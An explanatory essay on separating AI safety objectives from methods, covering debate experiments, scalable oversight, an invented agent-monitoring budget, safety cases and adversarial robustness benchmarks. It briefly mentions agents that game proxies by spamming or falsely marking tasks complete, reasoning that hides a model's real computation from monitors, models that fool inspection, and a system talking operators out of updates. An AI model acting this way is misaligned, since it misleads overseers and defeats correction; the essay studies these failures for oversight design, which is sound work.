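# Separating AI safety objectives from the methods proposed to achieve them

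## Objectives, methods and why they get confused

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Its objectives are the conditions a safe system has to meet, such as that people can check its work or switch it off. Its methods are ways of meeting those conditions, such as a training scheme. Researchers and their critics often confuse the two, partly because the field's vocabulary makes that easy, and they can then draw the wrong conclusion from a failed experiment.

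For example, an October 2026 experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the one to believe. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, argued over little-known scientific and technical developments, and each judge answered before and after reading the debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while weaker AI models acting as judges mostly gained little or nothing. In the runs where the researchers had not first planted a belief in the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not statistically significant, and Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%,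 slightly worse than guessing. Humans may have gained more partly because a judge who is already right 85% of the time has less room to improve, but that doesn't explain Gemma's decline.

A pessimist might conclude from these results that human oversight of systems more capable than ourselves is out of reach. On this view, humans cannot judge everything that future systems will produce, so AI judges will have to do much of it, and here the AI judges gained little from the debates. An objector might reply that Carro and colleagues tested one technique with one set of judges, and that another technique might serve those judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes one candidate, a format in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. With one pair of advisers, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average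 when the judge was weakest, but lost to debate when the judge was stronger.

The pessimist and the objector accept the same numbers but disagree about whether they are a finding about human oversight or about debate. The objector is right that they are about debate, but would be overreaching to conclude that another technique will work, rather than that one might. Nothing in the experiment supports the stronger claim. Even the human judges, whom debate did help, got more than four in ten answers wrong.

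### Objective, method, proxy, test

An objective is a condition that must hold for a system to count as safe in some respect. It doesn't specify how to meet that condition. A method is a specific technique proposed for meeting it. For example, one objective is that people can tell whether the system's answers are correct, and a method proposed for this is to have two copies of the system argue in front of a judge.

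Researchers can run a method, but they can only assess progress toward its objective through a proxy, a measurable substitute that may not match the objective. In the debate experiment, the proxy was the judges' accuracy on claims whose answers the researchers already knew, while the objective concerns questions whose answers nobody knows. Julian Michael, who works on debate, said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) that researchers want to know they are improving on things where "we don't even know what it means to do a better job".

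Like researchers, AI systems can pursue a proxy instead of the objective it stands for. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends spam because it has to maximise email responses, and another that marks a task complete without solving it. Both agents satisfy the measure without doing what people wanted.

A test is a procedure that measures a proxy under stated conditions, and its result depends on the proxy, the conditions, the method, the judge and the tasks. For example, two studies tested different procedures, both called debate, and got different results. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), judges skimmed a story under a time limit, and reading written arguments and counter-arguments for both answers did not help them. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*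 (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used questions from the same dataset, but its judges could not see the story and could question human debaters for as many rounds as they liked. These judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they dealt with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

The overseer is the person, team or weaker AI system that judges and corrects another system. The capability gap is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer.

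### Three objectives and six methods

Oversight, as an objective, means that overseers can reliably judge what a system does and correct it, even when the system is better at the task than they are. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect this to become harder as the capability gap widens. They therefore want AI to help humans oversee sufficiently powerful systems.

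An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order them. A system could do its job very well and still not be corrigible, for instance if it talked its operators out of an update. Some researchers have tried to formalize the idea mathematically.

A system is robust if it behaves acceptably when inputs and conditions differ from those in training. The inputs may just be unusual, or an attacker may have chosen them to make the system fail, for example by placing text on a web page that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction from its user.

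The methods that a newcomer to this literature will meet most often are these:

- Learning from human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly.
- Debate: two copies of a model argue for competing answers, each attacking the other's case, and a less capable judge decides between them.
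- Iterated amplification: a person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the answers of person and model together, and the cycle repeats with the improved model.
- Weak-to-strong training: a strong model learns from the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it picks up what the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's mistakes.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring: a person or another AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer and looks for signs of trouble.
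- Interpretability: researchers study the activity inside a model to find out what it is computing, so that they need not rely on its outputs alone.

Learning from human feedback is a clear example of the gap between method and objective. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters cannot distinguish true outputs from false ones, the training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. The procedure can run as designed, with diligent raters and a high-scoring model, and people will still be unable to rely on what the model tells them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because future models will behave in ways too complex for humans to evaluate reliably. Chain-of-thought monitoring has a similar weakness. Syed and colleagues list as a known failure of AI agents that their stated reasoning does not reflect the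 computation behind the answer, and a monitor who reads only the stated reasoning may find nothing wrong.

An objective can have many candidate methods, and a single method can contribute to several objectives. The first four methods in the list are mainly attempts at oversight, while interpretability, in the Google DeepMind plan, makes the other safeguards more effective. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long review of open problems, calls for a better understanding of which oversight proposals complement each other and which are interchangeable. Two proposals can be interchangeable only with respect to an objective they share, so someone has to state that objective separately before comparing them.

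### How the confusion arises

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "scalable oversight". *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it in the abstract as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at the task in hand, and in the introduction as the ability to supervise such systems reliably. It also discusses "scalable oversight techniques", including debate and amplification. This is harmless on its own, since these are techniques for addressing the problem.

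Other writers use "scalable oversight" to mean the techniques rather than the problem. The review of open problems defines it as a set of evaluation methods. The reference page *Scalable Oversight*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an approach in which AI systems supervise each other, with debate and iterated amplification as variants. Ansh's *Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization* narrows the term further, to strengthening the overseer until it is more capable than the system it oversees. Weak-to-strong training instead leaves the overseer weak and tries to make the system learn the right lesson anyway. Ansh regards them as two approaches to one problem and thinks researchers should mix them freely.

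Whether weak-to-strong training is part of scalable oversight or an alternative to it therefore depends on how scalable oversight is defined. The blog post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* suggests relying on weak-to-strong training if it works very well and scalable oversight doesn't work. This is good advice on Ansh's definition, but it makes no sense on the one in Bowman and colleagues' abstract, because if weak-to-strong training let people supervise more capable systems, scalable oversight would have worked.

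The sentence "scalable oversight doesn't work" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that debate and related methods have had disappointing results, or that nobody will ever be able to supervise a more capable system. Someone might have decent evidence for the first claim, but the second is far larger. Critics can be misread because of this ambiguity through no fault of their own. The main complaint in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* is that this line of research raises a chicken-and-egg problem in the argument for safety. A reader could accept that complaint and still expect people to find some other way of supervising capable systems.

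People also tend to name a research programme after its favourite technique, presumably because the technique is what a team builds and publishes. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field, has an entry headed "Weak-to-strong generalization". According to the entry, the aim is to find techniques that supervise superior models better than learning from human feedback does, which doesn't require weak-to-strong training. The entry includes a study of scaling laws for oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that this study compared four oversight games, including debate. The programme is therefore broader than its label, but if weak-to-strong training failed badly, someone who knew only the label might well write off the rest of the work.

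The confusion is deepest when a method becomes part of the problem statement. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, recalls in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) that when he entered the field, he thought the problem was to give an AI system the right utility function. A utility function is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is, which the system would then try to maximise. He came to see this as one design among several. Writers on AI risk reasoned as if any superintelligent system must work this way, but they seldom stated the assumption, so readers did not notice it and it was hard to question. Shah argued that a highly intelligent system need not pursue a goal in this sense, and he listed some alternatives, including a corrigible AI.

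In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether Shah was more hopeful about the alternatives or equally pessimistic about every approach. Dai himself was roughly equally pessimistic about all of them. Shah answered that he was "generally optimistic about AI safety" and that the well-documented problems with goal-directed agents made him "pessimistic about that particular approach". These attitudes are compatible because the first is about AI safety as a whole and the second is about one way of pursuing it. Shah's reply is an early example of someone explicitly separating the two.

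Separating the objective from the method made it clearer what Shah and Dai disagreed about, but it could not settle their argument. Shah's optimism came from a guess that an adequate, informal solution would very likely be good enough, and Dai had reasons to doubt that.

### Two errors

Running objectives and methods together invites two errors, which pull in opposite directions.

One mistake is to conclude from a failed method that the objective is hopeless. The pessimist who read about the AI judges did this. Parrish and colleagues did not, even though their own result was outright negative. They wrote that debate seemed unhelpful for reading comprehension but might still help in other set-ups, such as highly technical tasks. How much a failure, or a long run of failures, should lower hopes for the objective depends on why the methods failed.

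The other error is to conclude that a method for achieving an objective must exist because the objective is desirable. This is an easy mistake to make because so much writing on AI safety begins by explaining how badly the world needs a given property. Bowman and colleagues open this way, by stating that responsible development will need robust techniques for scalable oversight. But they write "if this is possible" before saying what such techniques would probably look like, and add that nobody has yet shown empirically that the proposed ones work. Dai had the same worry about corrigibility, noting in his exchange with Shah that some researchers were trying to invent a theory of it, "but I don't know if such a thing even exists in platonic theory space".

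## How to state a safety objective without naming a method

Safety objectives often begin as a demand for a particular safeguard. For example, a company plans to let an AI agent act on its computer systems, and someone on the team says that a person must approve every action first. Approval is a method, so to state the objective, the team has to work out what the approval is meant to achieve, then specify how much of that result they need and under what conditions.

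### Asking why

The first step is to ask why anyone wants the safeguard, and to keep asking until the answer names no technique. For example, a rule that a person must approve every action lets people catch harmful actions and stop them. That objective is oversight, which the overseers could also achieve by checking a sample of actions or relying on an automated alarm. The reason to catch harmful actions is to prevent damage. This objective doesn't require overseers, because an agent that never proposed anything harmful would also meet it.

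Each answer is an objective for the level below it and a method for the level above. Approving every action is a way to achieve oversight, and oversight is a way to prevent harm. Oversight is therefore an end or a means depending on which level the speaker starts from, and two people can argue for a long time before noticing that they started from different levels.

Software engineers had this argument in the 1990s. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) quote the common complaint that "one person's what is another's how" and test it on the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement could be about the turnstile, about admitting and excluding visitors, or about the zoo's profits. If it is about profits, the developers might reasonably recommend selling the zoo for its land. Jackson and Zave propose writing down at the start which events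 the requirement concerns, such as a visitor pushing the barrier or a coin entering the slot, and how to recognise each one. This stops people from changing level halfway through, though it doesn't prove that the turnstile is the right level to work at.

It makes sense to stop asking at the first answer that names no technique and that the people responsible can still act on. The team with the agent can do something about harmful actions on the company's systems, but not much about the safety of AI in general.

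A more general objective also permits options that nobody wanted. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants to avoid a harmful takeover by AI and gain the benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He points out that people could avoid a takeover without gaining those benefits by never building such a system, or by locking it in a box and never interacting with it. The company could likewise prevent every harmful action by switching the agent off. If the team would not accept that, their objective has to include the useful work they expect from the agent.

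### Filling in the condition

"Overseers can stop harmful actions" names no technique, but nobody could test it or compare two methods against it. Its author still has to settle five things:

1. Who or what must satisfy the condition: the agent alone, or the agent together with its monitors and the people watching it.
2. Over which situations it must hold, and whether these include an attacker who is trying to make it fail.
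3. Against what capability gap, in terms that someone can measure, such as how many of the agent's tasks the overseers could do themselves.
4. With what tolerated failure rate, and per what: per action, per day or per harmful action.
5. At what cost to the overseer, in hours or money.

It is easy to promise too much in the first item. The zoo wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. Jackson and Zave note that no software could strictly guarantee this, because a queue or a police cordon may keep a paying visitor out. They therefore require only that the machine not prevent the visitor from entering. Similarly, a developer can't promise that nobody will come to harm through an agent's work, but can make a promise about which of the agent's actions take effect.

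The capability gap is the item people most often leave out, perhaps because they have one particular model in mind. A reviewer who reliably spots bad code from a mediocre programmer may miss it in the work of someone better than she is, so a success rate measured at one gap is weak evidence about a wider one. In the earlier comparison of debate with step-by-step disagreement resolution, which format did better depended on the strength of the judge.

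The word "harmful" also needs to be defined. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, warns against assuming that people can reliably recognise what a convenient everyday noun refers to. In his example, an airline system is built around "flights", but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight. Similarly, the team has to decide whether the agent's action is harmful if someone reverses it ten minutes later, and whether a rude email counts as harmful.

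### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent attempts 10,000 actions a day, such as sending messages, changing files and placing orders, and that one in 1,000 is harmful, which makes ten a day. The company decides that at most one in 100,000 attempted actions may be harmful and still go through, or one every ten days. The agent attempts 100 harmful actions in that time, so the overseer may miss at most 1% of them.

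Suppose an automated monitor flags suspicious actions, a person reviews each flagged action, and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions. Each day it would flag about 200 of the 9,990 harmless actions, plus the 9.9 harmful ones it has to catch. At five minutes each, these roughly 210 reviews would take 17.5 hours, which is more than two people can do in a full working day.

Only about one flagged action in 21 is harmful, so the reviewers will spend most of their time approving actions and may get careless. If they wrongly approve 5% of the harmful actions they see, an average of half a harmful action a day gets through even when the monitor misses nothing, which is five times the limit. The 1% limit has to cover mistakes by both the monitor and the reviewers.

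The company can hold other arrangements to the same limit:

| Arrangement | Harmful attempts a day | Share the overseer may miss | Reviews a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every action | 10 | 1% | 10,000 | 833 |
| Monitor with 2% false alarms | 10 | 1% | 210 | 17.5 |
| Monitor with 0.5% false alarms | 10 | 1% | 60 | 5 |
| Agent retrained to attempt a tenth as many harmful actions; monitor with 2% false alarms | 1 | 10% | 201 | 16.7 |

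The safeguard that the team originally asked for, in the first row, would require more than a hundred people. In the last row, better training makes the requirement on the overseer ten times looser but saves the reviewers less than an hour, because nearly everything they look at is a false alarm. If their time is the constraint, the company should reduce the monitor's false alarms first. All of this holds whether the monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, stages a debate about each action or uses a technique that nobody has invented yet.

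The limit is still crude. It counts a misdirected email the same as a deleted customer database, so a real company would want separate limits for different degrees of harm. Because the limit is an average of one harmful action every ten days, it would also allow a whole year's worth, about 36, on the same afternoon. The monitor's miss rate applies to only one agent. A more capable successor might cause harm in ways that the monitor and the reviewers don't recognise, and the company would then have to measure the rate again, but the limit would stay the same.

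### Requirement, specification and assumptions

The example contains a limit that the company wants (one in 100,000), a target for the overseer (miss at most 1%) and an assumed fact that connects them (one attempted action in 1,000 is harmful). In their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson called these three things a requirement, a specification and a domain assumption. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes its definitions from the paper. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world because of the machine. A specification supports the requirement and is something that engineers can implement directly. A domain assumption describes how the world is with or without the machine. Zave sums up the paper's view of requirements by saying that "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only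 thing", where the environment is the part of the world that matters to the project.

Jackson writes the relationship as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that the requirement R must follow from the environment assumptions E and the specification S without further knowledge of the environment. At the zoo, R includes the condition that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect an entry, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the turnstile. That is enough because nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. If the lock were broken, the software could still meet its specification while visitors entered without paying.

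This is useful when something goes wrong. If too many harmful actions get through, the monitor may have missed more than 1% of the agent's harmful actions, in which case the method has failed. Or the agent may have begun attempting two harmful actions in 1,000, so that a monitor performing exactly as specified lets through twice the limit. In that case the assumption was false, and the company needs either a stricter target for the monitor or a better agent. Jackson thinks such cases deserve more attention. He distinguishes disasters caused by programming errors from those in which the software satisfies its specification but the results are still not what anyone intended.

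He adds that the assumptions must describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, which is hard when the system changes people's habits. If the company runs a trial for a week with fresh, attentive reviewers, it learns little about how the same reviewers will work six months later.

Some requirements can't be met by any machine unless its environment changes. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. No software can do this in an ordinary lift, because nothing in it identifies who pressed the button or who left. The customer would have to change the lift. Oversight can have the same problem. If harmful and harmless actions look alike in everything the overseers can observe, a cleverer overseer won't help, and the overseers will need more information. This doesn't make the requirement a bad one, but it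 rules out every method that relies on the existing information.

The split also removes an ambiguity in the word "objective", which in machine learning usually means the numerical function that training optimises. Kaindl and Ferdigg's *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety* starts from the worry that even a benevolent superintelligence could do serious harm if its goals did not exactly match ours, or if nobody could specify its objective function precisely. In Jackson's terms, an objective as we use the word here is a requirement, while an objective function belongs to the specification, which developers put into the machine in the hope that the world will turn out as they want.

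### Goals, strategies and evidence

A safety case arranges this material into a structured argument, supported by evidence, to convince someone that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A common layout has three layers. The top layer is a goal, which is a claim about the system. The middle layer is a strategy for supporting the goal, usually by breaking it into smaller claims. The bottom layer is the evidence for each of those claims.

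For the invented agent, the goal would be that at most one action in 100,000 is harmful and goes through. The strategy might be to make one claim about how often the agent attempts harm and another about how often the overseer misses it. An audit of past actions could support the first claim, and a trial in which testers plant harmful actions among ordinary ones could support the second.

Methods first appear in the strategy layer, beneath the goal. If the monitor does badly in the trial, the author has to remove that strategy, which leaves the goal in place but unsupported. The agent may still be safe, but nobody has an argument that it is. The author can then add another strategy under the same goal, such as removing the agent's permission to do the most damaging things. A team whose top claim was "our monitor catches harmful actions" couldn't put that alternative under it.

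### What training should produce, and why it would

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar distinction within the training process in his post "How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?" According to a reader's *Notes on how do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system*, he asks anyone proposing a way to train safe AI to tell a "training story" in two parts. In the training goal, they describe the model they hope to get, including how it works inside, and explain why it would be safe and good at its task. In the training rationale, they explain why the training would produce that model rather than another that fits the data equally well.

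His simple example is an image classifier. The goal is a model that recognises cats by the visual cues that people use, and the rationale explains why training should produce such a model. According to the notes, there is later evidence that image classifiers rely on different cues from people, so the rationale part of the story was wrong. That evidence doesn't show whether a classifier that did use human cues would be safe.

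Both the goal and the rationale can fail in a more ambitious proposal. Suppose developers train a model purely to predict, and people then study its internals to learn what it knows, without ever letting it act. The goal is doubtful because some of the model's predictions may be about themselves, so it is unclear whether a pure predictor is safe. The rationale is doubtful because a model that learns to predict people pursuing aims may learn to pursue aims itself. Developers could discard any model whose internals looked dangerous, but that might select for models that fool the inspection. A better inspection tool would help with that problem, but it would not settle whether a pure predictor is safe.

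According to the notes, every model that fits the goal's description must be safe, so a single dangerous model that fits it disproves the claim that the goal ensures safety. Hubinger also asks whether a slightly wrong assumption would lead to a harmless failure or a catastrophe.

His scheme showed that some of the field's vocabulary assumes a particular method. Researchers often divide alignment into an "outer" problem, choosing a function that would be good for a model to optimise, and an "inner" problem, getting a model that optimises it. Both assume that the way to build safe AI is to write down such a function and train a model to pursue it. A training story need not involve either step, so the division applies to one family of methods, not to alignment in general. Shah had found much the same about utility functions.

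A training goal is still not an objective in the full sense, because it specifies how the model works inside, which is already a means to safety. The scheme also leaves out proposals that involve no training, give no account of the model's inner workings, or aim to persuade people not to build dangerous systems. It is useful for comparing ways of training a model, but someone deciding whether to train one has to start from a more general objective.

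### Criteria for any method

Researchers can also say in advance what properties an acceptable method must have, without naming one. In *Desiderata for AI alignment*, an early and influential attempt, Paul Christiano looks for algorithms that are secure, competitive and scalable. A secure algorithm keeps working when an adversary tries to break it, which a lot of software does not. A competitive algorithm has a low safety tax, meaning that it takes little extra money or time and loses little performance compared with going without it. A scalable algorithm keeps working as AI systems become more capable.

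These criteria don't mention any technique, but they rule out many. Christiano thinks most research programmes are very unlikely to meet them. Because the criteria narrow the search so much, he would rather readers argue against the strong versions than quietly accept milder ones.

Carlsmith requires less than Christiano. On his definition, people can solve the alignment problem without being able to move safely to ever more capable systems or keep pace with extremely incautious competitors. A method that worked for one generation of AI and then broke down might meet Carlsmith's definition but not Christiano's, even if they agreed on every fact about it. Criteria that name no technique can still determine which techniques count as solutions, so anyone who adopts them should justify each one.

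### Principles and rules in law

Legislators also have to choose how specific to be, and their wording binds people for years. They can write a principle, such as that developers must keep their models secure from theft, or a rule that prescribes particular storage and access controls. A principle can outlast current techniques, but a company may interpret it in whatever way is most convenient, and an inspector may struggle to prove a breach. A rule is easier to check, but companies may have to keep following it after the prescribed technique has stopped working.

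In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues (2024) treat specificity as a matter of degree. For nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls and vulnerability reporting, they ask how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. Who specifies it matters because a law that requires "effective" oversight leaves the details to a regulator, a standards body or the company itself, and these may fill them in very differently. Several of the nine practices are themselves methods, so a law could require evaluations in the broadest terms and still commit everyone to evaluating, when the aim was to prevent harm.

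Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, mostly states a principle. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". Its second paragraph gives the broader purpose, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Measured against the five items above, these provisions settle who must be able to oversee (human beings), which systems the duty covers and when it applies. They put no number on "effectively", so the company in the example could not learn from them whether missing 1% of harmful actions is good enough. They also don't specify how much more capable than its overseers a system may be, or how many hours the oversight may take. Requiring natural persons fixes part of the method, because it appears to sto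 a company from handing oversight entirely to a second AI system, even one that missed fewer harmful actions than people do. There may be good reasons for that, since people might want a human in charge for accountability as well as accuracy. But accountability would then be a further objective, and it would be clearer to state it as one.

The article does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the start date of the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will fall under the duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety legislation take effect on 2 August 2028. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European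 Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal behind the delay changed the timing but not the content of Articles 9 to 15.

### Can ends and means be separated at all?

The procedure so far assumes that people can decide what they want before looking for techniques. Philosophers distinguish a technical part of the alignment problem, how to encode values in an AI system, from a normative part, which values to encode. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) credits this distinction to the philosopher Iason Gabriel. But in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel raises a serious objection to treating the two parts as independent, which is that the available techniques limit which values anyone can specify. For example, training that scores each outcome with a single number suits the aim of producing more of something,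 but is an awkward fit for the view that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

The same pressure applies to the invented agent. Suppose the monitor detects deleted files well but is bad at detecting messages that mislead customers. The team will be tempted to define "harmful" as deleting files. With that definition, the monitor will meet its target, but the misleading messages will still go out. This can happen without any dishonesty, because people naturally define a word by the cases they can detect.

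Gabriel's objection rules out writing a final list of objectives without knowing anything about the techniques. People learn which objectives they can set partly by trying to achieve them, and they will sometimes have to revise one because no available technique can express it.

They may still be able to tell the two apart. In the same article, Gabriel goes on to compare instructions, intentions, preferences, desires, interests and values as possible aims for AI to follow. He also argues that the central task is to find fair processes for choosing values, and one can ask whether a process is fair before knowing how engineers will encode the result. Even the claim that a technique limits which values people can specify makes sense only if someone can describe a value that the technique leaves out.

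A team that has to narrow its objective can keep the original wording next to the new one, with the reason for the change. For example, it could keep "No harmful actions, including misleading messages" on file beside "no deleted files". When a monitor that can recognise misleading messages becomes available, the team will know that it still wants to prevent them.

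## Testing the objective rather than the method, with robustness as the example

A team that states an objective without naming a method can write the test before choosing the method. For the hypothetical agent, the test would count harmful actions that take effect, whether training, a monitor or a reviewer was supposed to prevent them. A test that counted suspicious passages in the agent's chain of thought would exclude every method that doesn't read the chain of thought.

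The team should decide on the test before it sees how any candidate performs, or it will be tempted to define harm as whatever its favourite monitor detects. The testers should also use cases that the developers haven't seen. If developers know which harmful actions the testers will plant, they can raise their score by training a monitor to spot those and little else.

Researchers who work on image classifiers have done this kind of testing for more than a decade. Their problem is narrow, but it has an exact definition, competing methods and public scores.

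### An exact definition of robustness

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "lion". Someone who wants it to fail can usually make it return the wrong label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. A robust classifier would still return the right label. To test for robustness, researchers have to specify how large an alteration the classifier must withstand.

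Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set out the usual definition for their public benchmark. Let x be the picture, written as a list of pixel values, y its correct label and δ the change that someone makes to it. A classifier f is robust at x if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this holds.

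There are two common ways to measure the size of a change to a picture. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value, so a limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move every value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit of 1 allows a change of 255 steps to one value or of 8 steps to each of 1,000 values.

The definition does not depend on how the classifier was built. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, because there are too many possible changes to check, so testers can only find upper and lower bounds. Attacking the classifier gives an upper bound, because every picture on which an attack succeeds is a failure, and a better attack might succeed on some of the others. A mathematical certificate gives a lower bound, because the pictures it covers are safe, and some of the others may be too.

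### Two methods held to the same definition

In adversarial training, developers search for damaging alterations while they train the classifier and add the altered pictures to its training set. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) described this as the most successful of the defences that came without a guarantee, but pointed out that a tester can report only that a particular attack found no damaging change.

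Their own method, randomised smoothing, provides a certificate. It takes an existing classifier, makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each copy, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. The noise is much larger than the alterations it protects against, and one can think of it as drowning them out. Cohen and colleagues proved that the label cannot change as long as the ℓ2 size of the alteration is below

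R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB is the probability that it gives the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into about 1.28 and 0.1 into about −1.28.

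Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "lion" and 10% "golden retriever". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixels by 16 steps each and the answer would still be "lion".

The proof uses the least favourable classifier that fits those two percentages. Its boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture a distance d towards the boundary, the share of copies labelled "lion" falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. The share is still 75% at a distance of 0.3. It reaches 50% at 0.64, and beyond that the vote can switch to "golden retriever". Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

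More noise enlarges the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the pictures. Their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, show how quickly that becomes difficult:

| Noise (σ) | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

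Later versions first remove most of the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of model often used to generate images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the diffusion model misjudges the noise, which makes the classifier less accurate. Its remedy was to train the classifier to handle those errors, which gave the best certified ℓ2 results up to then on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

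### What the benchmark scores show

RobustBench, a benchmark by Croce and colleagues, runs the same four attacks on every classifier and publishes the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a 2019 model listed on its package page scores 59.53%. By March 2021, the best entry had reached 66.56%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed all 186 adversarially trained models in the benchmark, and the best scored 75.28%. None of the CIFAR-10 models in the survey is more recent than 2024.

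So one altered picture in four still fools the best of these models. That model also has a safety tax, because it gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, whereas the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5%. The average gap for the 98 models in this category is 12 percentage points, or 7.6 when Bunzel compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

Published scores don't show whether adversarial training or smoothing is more robust. One of the strongest adversarially trained ImageNet models has 62.3% accuracy under attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, while smoothing has a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound. The two limits also allow different changes. Changing every value in a standard ImageNet image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 size of about 6, far beyond the certified radius,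 while changing a single value by 127/255 stays within that radius but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same images under the same limit, and report an attack result and a certificate for each.

The benchmark doesn't do this, because Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with a random component, which rules out smoothing. They had good reason to exclude them. Randomness makes the standard attacks much less effective without necessarily making the classifier more robust, so a randomised classifier could get a misleadingly high score. They preferred to score only the methods they could test reliably, and they intend to lift the restriction if someone finds a dependable way to test the rest. The benchmark is therefore neutral only among the methods it admits, although the definition behind it favours no method.

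They were cautious because many published defences had looked strong until someone tested them harder. In one case, the developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. The benchmark's standard attacks reduced it to 18.5%, and a more persistent version of one of those attacks reduced it to 7.4%.

Testers have to fix in advance the quantity they are measuring, which here is accuracy under the worst change within the limit. They don't have to fix the attacks they use to search for that change, and a developer can build a defence that stops a known set of attacks and little else. Croce and colleagues run their standard attacks on every defence, flag results that look suspicious, invite outsiders to attack each defence in whatever way suits it, and publish the lowest accuracy that anyone finds.

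### What the definition leaves out

Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every value in it. A person sees the same picture, but the distance between the two versions is very large, so the guarantee of 0.64 doesn't cover the shift. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) recounts earlier findings that shifts and rotations defeat good classifiers, and that colour changes that preserve brightness can push accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. Robustness within a bounded distance is a proxy for what people want, which is a classifier that copes with any change they would ignore themselves.

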